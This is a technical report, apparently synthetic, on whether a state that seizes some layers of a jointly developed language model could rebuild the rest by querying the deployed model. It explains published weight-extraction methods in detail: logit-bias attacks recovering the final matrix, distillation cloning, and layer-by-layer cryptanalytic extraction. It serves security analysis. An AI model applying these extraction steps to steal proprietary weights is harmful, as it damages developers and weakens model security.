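# Combining seized partial weights with query access to the full deployed model

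## What is seized, what queries give, and what counts as a copy

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the full set and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's permission, so developers who sell access through a website or a programming interface (an API) usually keep the weights secret. Countries that train a model together could also divide the weights, with each country's computers holding only some of the model's layers.

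Suppose that one host state then seizes the computers on its soil and obtains an exact copy of part of the model. Suppose also that the state can query the full deployed model as any customer can, and that the answers give it indirect information about the whole. Could the state combine the two into a near-complete copy?

### Who has proposed splitting a model, and why

The most explicit plan for split custody is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note on how a US-led coalition might build artificial general intelligence. Each founding country would host data centres and hold an encrypted part of the weights, which the members could unlock only if two-thirds of them agreed. The split is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the system exists. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized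 Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposed a commercial version, in which paid participants each hold a shard of a jointly trained model. Splitting the weights protects the value of the credentials that participants earn to use the model, which would fall if somebody could carry off a copy and run it more cheaply elsewhere. Other proposals would spread the computing across borders without dividing the weights. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized economies to pool their data centres, because none of them can afford frontier training alone and dependence on American or Chinese models exposes them to a cut-off. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote after the US government used export controls to shut down the model Fable 5. He estimated that a similar project, with chips in several host countries, would cost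 roughly $500 billion over four years, and he offered the plan partly to show how unlikely it is.

How much of the model a state gets by seizing a site depends on how the partners divide training among their sites. Under data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different text, and combines its updates with those of the other sites, so a state that seizes one site already has all the weights. This is close to current practice. Google described splitting the model only within each of its "superpods" (large groups of linked chips) and using data parallelism between them, in a passage that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reproduces. A seizure could also yield all the weights under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), because its single joint cluster might later pass whole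 weights to licensed bodies in each member state.

Encrypted shares give the opposite result, because one seized share would contain no usable layers. A footnote to the forum version of the Forethought note *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into shares so that any number of shares below a set threshold reveals nothing. But this protects weights only in storage. Ordinary chips need readable numbers to train a model or answer a query, so some site holds readable weights while the model runs, and physical control over that site matters a great deal. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the news outlet Transformer that developers should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure in data centres abroad.

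The question of partial seizure therefore arises for one arrangement, in which each site holds readable weights for only some of the layers.

### How a transformer divides between sites

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to them. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, and another, the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. The length of these vectors, called the hidden dimension, is the same throughout the stack.

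After the last layer, the final projection layer multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *W* to produce the logits *z* = *Wh*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer needs only the vectors from the layer below, so a developer can cut the stack between any two layers and run each block, or pipeline stage, at a different site. In a training step, each site runs its layers and sends the resulting vectors to the next, until the last site computes the logits and measures the error. Correction signals then pass back through the sites in reverse order, and each site updates its own weights without receiving the others'. Long cites a group that trained a model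 of one billion weights this way over links of 500 megabytes a second, with about 20 per cent less throughput than centralised training. He also notes that pipeline training needs relatively less communication as models grow, which makes it a plausible choice for distant sites.

Llama 2 70B, a model whose weights Meta published in 2023, can serve as a worked example. It is far behind the best models of 2026 and no state would need to seize it, but its layout is public. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *Platypus2-70B / config.json*, which belongs to a model built on Llama 2 70B, lists 80 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. (The figure of 4,096 in the same file is the longest input, in tokens.) From these settings one can calculate that each layer has about 856 million weights and the whole model about 69 billion. Divided among four sites of 20 layers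 each, it looks like this:

| Site | Layers | Also holds | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | table that turns tokens into vectors | 17.4 billion |
| 2 | 21–40 | nothing else | 17.1 billion |
| 3 | 41–60 | nothing else | 17.1 billion |
| 4 | 61–80 | final projection layer | 17.4 billion |

At two bytes per weight, any one site's share takes up about 35 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick.

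The whole model computes *f*₄(*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)))) for an input text *x*, where *f*₁ to *f*₄ are the calculations at the four sites. A state that has seized site 2 knows *f*₂ exactly, can observe the whole model's output for inputs it chooses, and has to find substitutes for the other three functions. Its fragment is useless alone because the layers at site 2 only turn vectors into other vectors. Without *f*₁ the state has no proper vectors to feed them, and without *f*₃ and *f*₄ it cannot turn the results into text. A state that has seized site 1 is in a somewhat better position, since for any text it can calculate the vectors that enter the missing part.

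All of this assumes that the seized layers come from the finished model. Developers keep adjusting weights until release, so a fragment from halfway through training would match the deployed model less well.

### What queries return

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual query attack in three steps. The attacker designs inputs *x*₁ to *x<sub>N</sub>*, records the target model's answers *M*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), and trains a surrogate model *M′* to minimize the total discrepancy between *M′*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) and *M*(*x<sub>i</sub>*). Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here the target is the teacher and the surrogate is the student. How much the student can learn from each query depends on what the developer lets the interface return.

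The most restricted access returns only text. For each position in the answer, the state learns which token the model produced. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each position gives at most 15 bits of information.

Log-probabilities reveal much more than the chosen token alone. They are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, including those it did not pick. Some interfaces return them only for the few most likely tokens. A complete list would equal the logits minus a single constant, which would put the state one step from the model's last internal vector. In the worked example, a complete list could carry several thousand times as much information per position as the chosen token.

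A fine-tuning service lets customers upload their own examples. The developer continues training a private version of the model on them and runs that version for the customer, who never sees the weights. But the customer chooses the examples that change the weights, can compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and often receives the training loss, which reflects the probability the model assigned to the uploaded text.

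Internal activations, the vectors that pass between layers, reveal the most, but commercial interfaces seldom return them. In a pipeline split, every site routinely receives activations from its neighbours, so a state that logged this traffic would have more to work with than its own weights. For site 2, the incoming vectors are direct examples of the missing *f*₁'s output. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which attackers used activations from decentralised training to reconstruct the training data.

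This ordering is rough, since a fine-tuning service that returns only text may reveal less for some purposes than a full list of log-probabilities. Every kind of query access lasts only as long as the remaining partners keep answering, and they may well refuse after a seizure.

### Exact, functional and capability copies

Whether the state succeeds depends on what it is trying to make.

An exact copy has the original weights, or weights that differ only in ways that leave every output the same. For example, each feed-forward network in Llama 2 70B has 28,672 intermediate units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, changes the file without changing the model's outputs. One could also shuffle the 8,192 positions of the internal vector, but only by applying the same shuffle in all 80 layers. A state that wants to attach rebuilt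 layers to seized ones must therefore make the rebuilt layers use the seized layers' ordering of these positions.

A state that holds site 2 lacks about 52 billion weights, or some 830 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. If the weights are as irregular as random numbers and the model returns only text, an exact copy would require more than 55 billion tokens of output, since each token carries at most 15 bits. The state would also have to calculate the weights from those answers, which is harder than collecting them. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

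A functional copy has different weights from the original, but its outputs closely match the original's on each input. A state would want a functional copy if it planned to predict how the deployed model will respond, or to search privately for inputs that make it fail. Many different sets of weights would qualify, and the test is whether the outputs agree on a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones.

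A capability copy only has to perform about as well as the original. It can phrase everything differently and make different mistakes. This is the loosest grade of copy, and probably the one that matters for most purposes a government might have, from writing software to military planning. Long sets his standard of security at about this level, requiring that nobody be able to extract a usable version of the model with less computing than it would take to train one from scratch.

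Recovering an exact copy can take far more data than recovering one that only matches the original's accuracy. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who infers the weights of image-recognition networks from a chip's power consumption. Even with no measurement noise, which is unrealistically favourable to the attacker, exact recovery of simple networks could take more than 150,000 traces (a trace is the power record of one run). Matching accuracy alone took orders of magnitude fewer, and 5,000 traces were enough for one network of eight layers. Rounding explains part of the difference. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values in 16-bit arithmetic lie about 0.008 apart, so a small contribution to a running sum can vanish, and several candidate weights then fit the same observation. The attacker cannot tell which of them is the true weight,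 but any of them will do for a working model. Deeper networks needed more traces even to match accuracy. One of 11 layers needed 20,000, and for one of 21 layers 200,000 were not enough.

The lower the grade of copy, the less obvious it is that the fragment helps. Distillation needs no stolen weights, and Zhao and colleagues mention allegations, some of them contested, that developers have used it to match leading models at much lower cost. So for a capability copy, the fragment's value should be measured against what the state could have achieved through queries alone, perhaps starting from a freely available model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes recovering one layer of a deployed transformer, leaves open the similar question of whether such theft threatens developers any more than distillation already does. For an exact copy, the fragment clearly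 helps, because it supplies a quarter of the weights, but the state may be unable to recover the rest.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has measured how good a copy an attacker can make with a quarter of a large language model's layers and query access to the whole model.

Most of the closest published cases differ from the seizure in how much of the model the attacker holds. Attackers who target a production model through its API, or distil it, start with none of its weights. In experiments on partly exposed language models, the attacker usually has all but a few layers. Research on pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights and retraining the rest, is closer in quantity. But those researchers choose to keep the weights that matter most, while a state that seizes a data centre gets whichever 20 layers were running there.

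## Recovering the final layer of production models through their APIs

In the winter of 2023–24, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and 13 colleagues recovered the last weight matrix of two OpenAI models using only paid queries to the public API. They published the method in March 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A state that had seized part of a model might try the same method on the rest.

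According to the web post that accompanies *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the team found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November, warned the affected companies in December and then waited for a 90-day disclosure period to end. OpenAI let them test the attack on its models and confirmed the results. The team deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the size of GPT-3.5-turbo.

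### Why the last matrix leaks

Llama 2 70B computes its logits in the final step, *z* = *Wh*, where the matrix *W* has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Every logit vector the model can produce is a weighted sum of those columns, with the entries of *h* as the weights, so the 32,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent ways.

A made-up model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows what an attacker can do with this. Suppose that three prompts produce the internal vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, −3). The attacker sees neither these vectors nor *W*, only the last three columns of this table:

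| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus twice those for prompt 1. Every further prompt the attacker sends will also give a column of logits that is a linear combination of the first two, so the hidden dimension must be two.

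The standard tool for finding such a pattern among thousands of long columns is the singular value decomposition. It finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors varies and gives a number, the singular value, for the amount of variation in each. For the three columns above, the singular values are 8.0, 6.3 and 0. With a real model, rounding errors make the surplus values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stopped.

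The attacker can recover the matrix *W* from the same data, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the example, the attacker can take the first two logit columns as a four-by-two table *W̃*. This equals the true *W* multiplied by a two-by-two matrix *G*, whose columns are the secret vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying *W̃* by the internal vector (−2, 1) gives exactly the logits of prompt 3, as does multiplying *W* by the true vector (1, −3). In general, the method yields *W̃* = *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible square matrix with as many rows as the hidden dimension.

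An attacker can narrow *G* down somewhat. Most language models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last matrix, so these vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on an ellipsoid. The shape of that ellipsoid determines *W* up to a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. But the number of logit vectors needed to fit the ellipsoid is about half the square of the hidden dimension, or about 34 million for Llama 2 70B, and the computing time grows as the sixth power of the dimension. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million weights and a hidden dimension of 64, and concluded that known methods could not do this at production scale.

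The remaining rotation cannot be found from outputs. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that rotating the internal vectors and applying the opposite rotation to *W* leaves every logit unchanged for every prompt.

### What the attack on OpenAI's models cost

No commercial API returned complete logit vectors. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four other tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the model's most likely token. Within a query, every log-probability differs from its logit by the same constant, so subtracting the most likely token's log-probability from another token's, and then subtracting the bias, gives the difference between their original logits. At four tokens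 per query, a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 8,000 queries for each prompt.

The team showed that the attack would work with much less API access. Suppose the API returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering another token's score by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, moving its log-probability from *y* to *y′*. The other token's original probability is (exp(*y* − *y′*) − 1) / (1/e − 1). This takes one query per token, though the result is less precise.

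The team tried the attack on five OpenAI models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage, for $16 in total. To protect the weights, they did not extract it from the other three models. The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo is therefore an extrapolation, and it applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

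The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix on open models. The open model closest to the worked example was LLaMA 65B, which has the same hidden dimension and vocabulary as Llama 2 70B. With direct access to its logits, the researchers found the dimension to within 2 of the true value, 8,192, and the matrix with an error of 0.00005. These errors are so small partly because the researchers had the real matrix and used the best-fitting *G* to line up the recovered one with it. An attacker without the real matrix would have an equally accurate *W̃* but no way to line it up.

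Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 complete next-token distributions from GPT-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only raise the count.

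Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the method. The space that a model's logits span works as a signature, because even a small amount of further training moves it. Among successive training snapshots of a small Pythia model, an output from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's space but not those of the snapshots before and after it. In the worked example, a state that had seized site 4, which holds *W*, could use log-probabilities for enough tokens to check whether the deployed model still uses the same *W*. This would help it judge whether its fragment is likely to come from the released version or from an earlier point in training. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that if the logits change while the space stays the same, the developer has altered something other than the last matrix, such as earlier layers or a hidden prompt.

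### What APIs expose in 2026

Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both changes made it harder to combine logit bias with log-probabilities. After OpenAI's change, the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities that customers saw. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

These changes made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. A customer who can still set a logit bias can raise one token's score until the model picks it, and the bias needed gives the logit. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as before. Finlayson and colleagues argued that removing logit bias would be an effective defense, as they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but they were reluctant to recommend this because customers use it to block unwanted words and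 steer the text. OpenAI still offered logit bias in mid-2025, along with the top token's log-probability, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had restricted their APIs further, returning one log-probability for each token the model produces and accepting no logit bias. The paper's attack, NightVision, works under those limits. It sends thousands of prompts made of mixed scripts and symbols, and samples each one many times until the same few thousand tokens have appeared under most of them. The log-probabilities of those shared tokens form a table whose singular values indicate the hidden dimension. Across 32 open models, the average error in the hidden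 dimension was 23 per cent, and the estimate was exact for four of them. The team also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, to within about 53 per cent for models of more than three billion weights.

NightVision gives only a rough estimate of the hidden dimension and recovers no weights. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. A state that had seized weights would learn little from this estimate, because anyone who holds a single layer can read the hidden dimension from the shape of its matrices.

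Researchers keep finding smaller leaks. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) shows that 20 log-probabilities from one API call reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes how rounding can reveal the values that enter a logit-bias calculation, on services that still offer logit bias. As a defense, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits to conceal the hidden dimension. Simple random noise may not conceal it well. In Khilar's toy model, the dimension was still readable when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

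This is probably the easiest leak for the partners in a joint project to close. Their API can return only text, or one log-probability per token without accepting a logit bias, and no published method recovers the final matrix from either. The partners are unlikely to offer more access than that to a state that has just seized a site.

### How much of the model this is

In Llama 2 70B the final projection layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or 262 million, which is 0.38 per cent of the model's 69 billion. A state that held site 2 and also recovered this layer would increase its share of the weights from 24.8 to 25.2 per cent.

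The final layer's share of the weights rises with vocabulary size, and newer models tend to have larger vocabularies. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, would raise the share to 1.2 per cent in a model otherwise like Llama 2 70B. The share is smaller in very large models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024 with 671 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 129,280 and a hidden dimension of 7,168. Its final matrix has 927 million weights, or 0.14 per cent of the total.

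The method does not extend to deeper layers, because it depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication and every layer below contains non-linear steps. The web post for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* says the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, at least not directly. So far researchers have recovered deeper layers exactly only in much smaller and simpler networks.

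Khilar argues that part of the obstacle is missing information, which no technique could supply. He built a toy layer with a hidden dimension of 64 and fed it inputs that varied in only eight directions. In one of its two weight matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers affected only the response to inputs that never occurred, so he could change them without altering any output. A real model receives far more varied inputs, so the undetermined fraction is probably smaller. But the example shows that even perfect knowledge of a layer's outputs can leave most of its weights undetermined.

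### Joining the recovered layer to a seized stage

Nobody has tried to attach a matrix recovered this way to genuine layers from the same model, so what follows is an inference from the algebra.

Suppose the state holds site 3, with layers 41 to 60, and has obtained *W̃* = *WG*. The seized layers write their results in the model's original coordinates, meaning the order, scale and direction that training gave to the 8,192 positions of the internal vector. *W̃* works only with vectors in different coordinates, so combining the two would produce nonsense, even with perfect copies of layers 61 to 80 in between. Retraining those layers would not easily compensate for the mismatch, because each layer only adds a correction to the vector it receives, and what the seized layers wrote remains in the vector that reaches *W̃*.

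The natural fix is to insert another matrix just before *W̃* and train it. The correct matrix is the inverse of *G*, which has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million. Learning these is easier than learning the 262 million weights of *W* from scratch, so the recovered layer would save the state about three-quarters of the work on that one matrix. It would not help with the other 17.1 billion weights at site 4.

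The fragment might help to find *G*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* proves that queries alone can never determine *W* exactly, and the proof works by changing all the earlier layers to compensate for a change in *W*. The 20 real layers the state holds are fixed, so in principle only one choice of *G* (or very few) would fit both those layers and the observed outputs. But to find it, the state would need working substitutes for the other missing layers at the same time, and building those is the hard part of the problem.

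The state would be much better placed at site 4, where it would hold *W* itself. Given a full list of log-probabilities for a prompt, it could solve for the internal vector that entered *W*. It could not recover the vector's original length, which the rescaling step discards. The state would therefore know what its 20 layers had produced for any prompt it sent, and could train replacements for layers 1 to 60 until the seized layers gave the same result. Each answer would supply 8,192 target values instead of one chosen token. The state would lose this advantage if the API returned only text.

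### Cloning the rest by distillation

One experiment does continue from the recovered layer to the rest of the model, with no seized weights. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) attacked distilGPT-2, an open model with six layers and about 81 million weights, as if it were behind an API. They first recovered the final matrix up to *G* from fewer than 10,000 queries. They then froze that matrix and the table that turns tokens into vectors, and trained new layers between the two by distillation, mainly to match distilGPT-2's next-token probabilities on text from WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. The whole attack took less than 24 hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent.

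They trained students with four to eight layers and compared them by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better):

| Model | Weights | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Increase over the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 6 layers | 81.0 million | 1,826 | – |
| Student, 4 layers | 67.0 million | 2,013 | 10.3% |
| Student, 6 layers | 81.2 million | 1,959 | 7.3% |
| Student, 7 layers | 88.3 million | 1,922 | 5.3% |
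| Student, 8 layers | 95.4 million | 1,940 | 6.3% |

On a larger set of Wikipedia text not used for training, the six-layer student was 7.7 per cent worse than the teacher. Its internal vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's (cosine similarity 0.977, where 1 means the same direction).

The results Gharami and colleagues report do not support their description of this as a high-fidelity replica of a production-grade model. A perplexity of 1,826 means the teacher was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. Models of this kind normally score in the tens on Wikipedia text, so the teacher was probably not working properly because of a problem in the set-up, and it is easy to come within 7 per cent of a broken teacher. They also report a divergence of 15.7 between the six-layer student's predictions and the teacher's. Zero would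 mean identical predictions, and if the figure is an average per token, the two sets of probabilities are very different.

Even if one accepts the results, they do not carry over to a large model. Each layer in the table adds about 7.1 million weights, so roughly 38.6 million of the teacher's 81 million lie outside its layers. Nearly all of these are in the token embedding table, which distilGPT-2 also uses as its final matrix. The attackers therefore began with almost half of the model, in altered coordinates. For Llama 2 70B, which has some 850 times as many weights, the final matrix would give them only 0.38 per cent. They also assumed an API that returns more logits per query than the hidden dimension, without rounding or noise, and few if any commercial services offer that in 2026.

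The experiment also avoids the coordinate problem. Gharami and colleagues say that they can ignore *G*, which is right for their purpose because they trained every layer from scratch, so the new layers could adapt to whatever coordinates the stolen matrix came in. Seized layers, however, already have their own coordinates. The results also don't show how much the stolen matrix helped, because every student contained it. Without a student trained on the same queries with its own ordinary matrix, we can't tell whether distillation alone would have done as well.

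## Recovering small networks exactly, layer by layer

Researchers have recovered neural networks from their outputs alone, with nearly every weight correct to several decimal places. These networks had thousands of weights instead of billions and were much simpler than transformers. The attackers work upwards from the input one layer at a time, so they already know every layer below the one they are recovering. A state that had seized site 1 in the worked example would likewise know every layer below layer 21.

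Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because the attacker works out the weights from chosen inputs, much as a codebreaker works out a secret key.

### How a kink reveals a neuron's weights

Most of these attacks target networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive. Otherwise the neuron is off and outputs zero. The network's output therefore consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

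Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two neurons:

- *A* = max(0, 2*x* + *y* − 4)
- *B* = max(0, −*x* + 2*y* + 1)

Its output is 3*A* + 2*B*. An attacker who sees only the output keeps *y* at 0, increases *x*, and measures the slope in both directions by comparing the outputs for neighbouring inputs:

| Range of *x* | Neuron that is on (secret) | Slope in *x* | Slope in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
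| below 1 | *B* | −2 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| above 2 | *A* | 6 | 3 |

The slopes change by 6 and 3 at the kink at *x* = 2, so *A*'s weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The position of the kink gives the bias, because 2*x* + *y* plus the bias must equal zero there, so the bias is −4. The attacker does not need the true scale, since doubling *A*'s weights and bias and halving the 3 in front of it leaves every output the same.

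At *x* = 1 the slopes change by 2 and −4, which suggests weights of 1 and −2, but the true weights are −1 and 2. The attacker cannot determine the sign from the kink, because max(0, *t*) and max(0, −*t*) bend by the same amount at the same place. The sign determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Here the attacker can try all four combinations of signs for *A* and *B*, and only the correct one makes the output flat between 1 and 2. A layer of *n* neurons has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so this quickly becomes infeasible as layers get wider.

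A neuron in the second layer also produces kinks, but its inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can't set directly. Instead, the attacker moves the network's input a small step in many directions around a kink and measures the change of slope each time. Because the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate how each step altered its outputs, so the measurements form a set of linear equations for the second-layer neuron's weights. First-layer neurons that are off at that point contribute nothing, so each kink gives only some of the weights, and the attacker has to merge the results from several kinks of the same neuron. The attacker then repeats the process for each later hidden layer. The final layer has no ReLU, so its weights can be calculated directly from the outputs already collected.

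### From three hidden layers to eight

Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of one type of neural network determine its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. Practical attacks on deeper networks date from 2020, when Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered a network of about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using roughly three million queries. Their method for finding signs took exponential time, and their deepest network had only three hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output). *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposed defending networks by inserting small extra networks that barely change the output but add misleading kinks.

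In 2024 Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover signs in polynomial time. The attacker nudges the input so that one neuron's sum changes as much as possible, and the network's output usually changes more on the side where that neuron is on. They demonstrated this on a network with 1.2 million weights and eight hidden layers, but assumed the attacker already had all the weights up to sign. When Hanna Foerster and colleagues ran both steps on a smaller eight-layer network, they could not complete the fourth layer in 36 hours.

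*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons for this barrier. First, if only two neurons are on in an early layer, small steps in the input can change everything above it in only two independent ways, which is too few to determine three or more weights. In the fourth layer of one network, only about 6 per cent of kinks gave a unique answer. By combining the partial answers from pairs of kinks, Liu and colleagues could use at least 90 per cent of them. Second, kinks from deeper layers can look like kinks from the layer under attack, so they added tests to filter these out.

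All of this requires the network's exact numerical output. Many services return only a label, such as "cat", which is closer to the situation of a state that receives only text. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack on networks of up to 100,000 weights. The attack took several hours on one processor core, but it worked only for networks with a single output, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Carlini and colleagues published a polynomial-time version in 2025, though for trained networks they tested the sign step by looking inside the model.

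In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the whole label-only attack on trained networks (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The attacker follows the boundary between two labels, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The neuron's weights affect the boundary's direction only on the side where the neuron is active, so the attacker can find the neuron's sign by comparing the directions before and after the bend. This step needs no further queries.

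The table compares the main results of Liu and colleagues with those of Ito and colleagues, all for networks that classify small images:

| Attack | Inputs | Hidden layers | Queries | Time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, exact outputs | 3,072 | 8 layers of 8 neurons | 930 million | 19.5 hours | 99.90% of effective weights |
| Liu and colleagues, exact outputs | 784 | 8 layers of 8 neurons | 300 million | 1.8 hours | 99.68% of effective weights |
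| Liu and colleagues, exact outputs | 784 | 8 layers of 16 neurons | – | – | stopped at layer 7 |
| Ito and colleagues, labels only | 784 | 4 layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | 2 minutes after collecting the answers | all active neurons |
| Ito and colleagues, labels only | 784 | 6 layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | over an hour after collecting the answers | all active neurons |

An effective weight is one that can influence the output within the range of inputs tested. Neurons that are on for at most 1 per cent of random inputs do not count as "active". The label-only copies shown matched the original's label on 98.5 and 99.9 per cent of random inputs.

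The 99.90 per cent figure overstates how well the attack handles deep layers, because about 98 per cent of that network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In layers 3 to 8, Liu and colleagues recovered between 90 and 95 per cent of the weights. For about a quarter of inputs, the copy would have used at least one of the missing weights. On the rest, its error was below 0.04 per cent.

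The label-only attack also needs a very large number of queries for the size of the network. Ito and colleagues used some 7.5 million queries per weight on the six-layer network, which has about 14,000 weights.

### Why the method does not carry over to large transformers

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the network is a fully connected ReLU network running in 64-bit arithmetic. At most the first of these assumptions holds for large language models.

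Llama 2 and most other recent language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their outputs have no kinks. With ReLU, the attacker can find a point where a single neuron switches while everything else stays linear. In a smooth network, every neuron can bend the output at every point, so the attacker observes only the combined curvature.

Two papers from August 2026 show that an attacker can still recover weights from this curvature if they can query one feed-forward network directly. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied small image-classifying transformers with a hidden dimension of 64. They measured how the slope of one feed-forward network's output changed for every pair of input directions. Each measurement is a different combination of the same terms, one per neuron, and each term depends on the direction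 of that neuron's weights. With 8,193 queries they recovered 87 to 91 per cent of these directions closely (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). They fitted the remaining parameters with another 12,000 queries and put the rebuilt network back into the original transformer, which then made the same prediction as before on 93 to 95 per cent of images. The rest of the transformer was original, so this shows that one rebuilt part can work among genuine ones.

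The feed-forward networks in Llama 2 are of a more complicated gated type, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums together. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, handled this type by querying each input *x* together with its opposite, −*x*. The sum and the difference of the two answers separate the sign of the gate from the other unknowns. They tested parts of real language models:

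| Model | Part recovered | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | all 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | below 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | all inputs and outputs | 0.49% |

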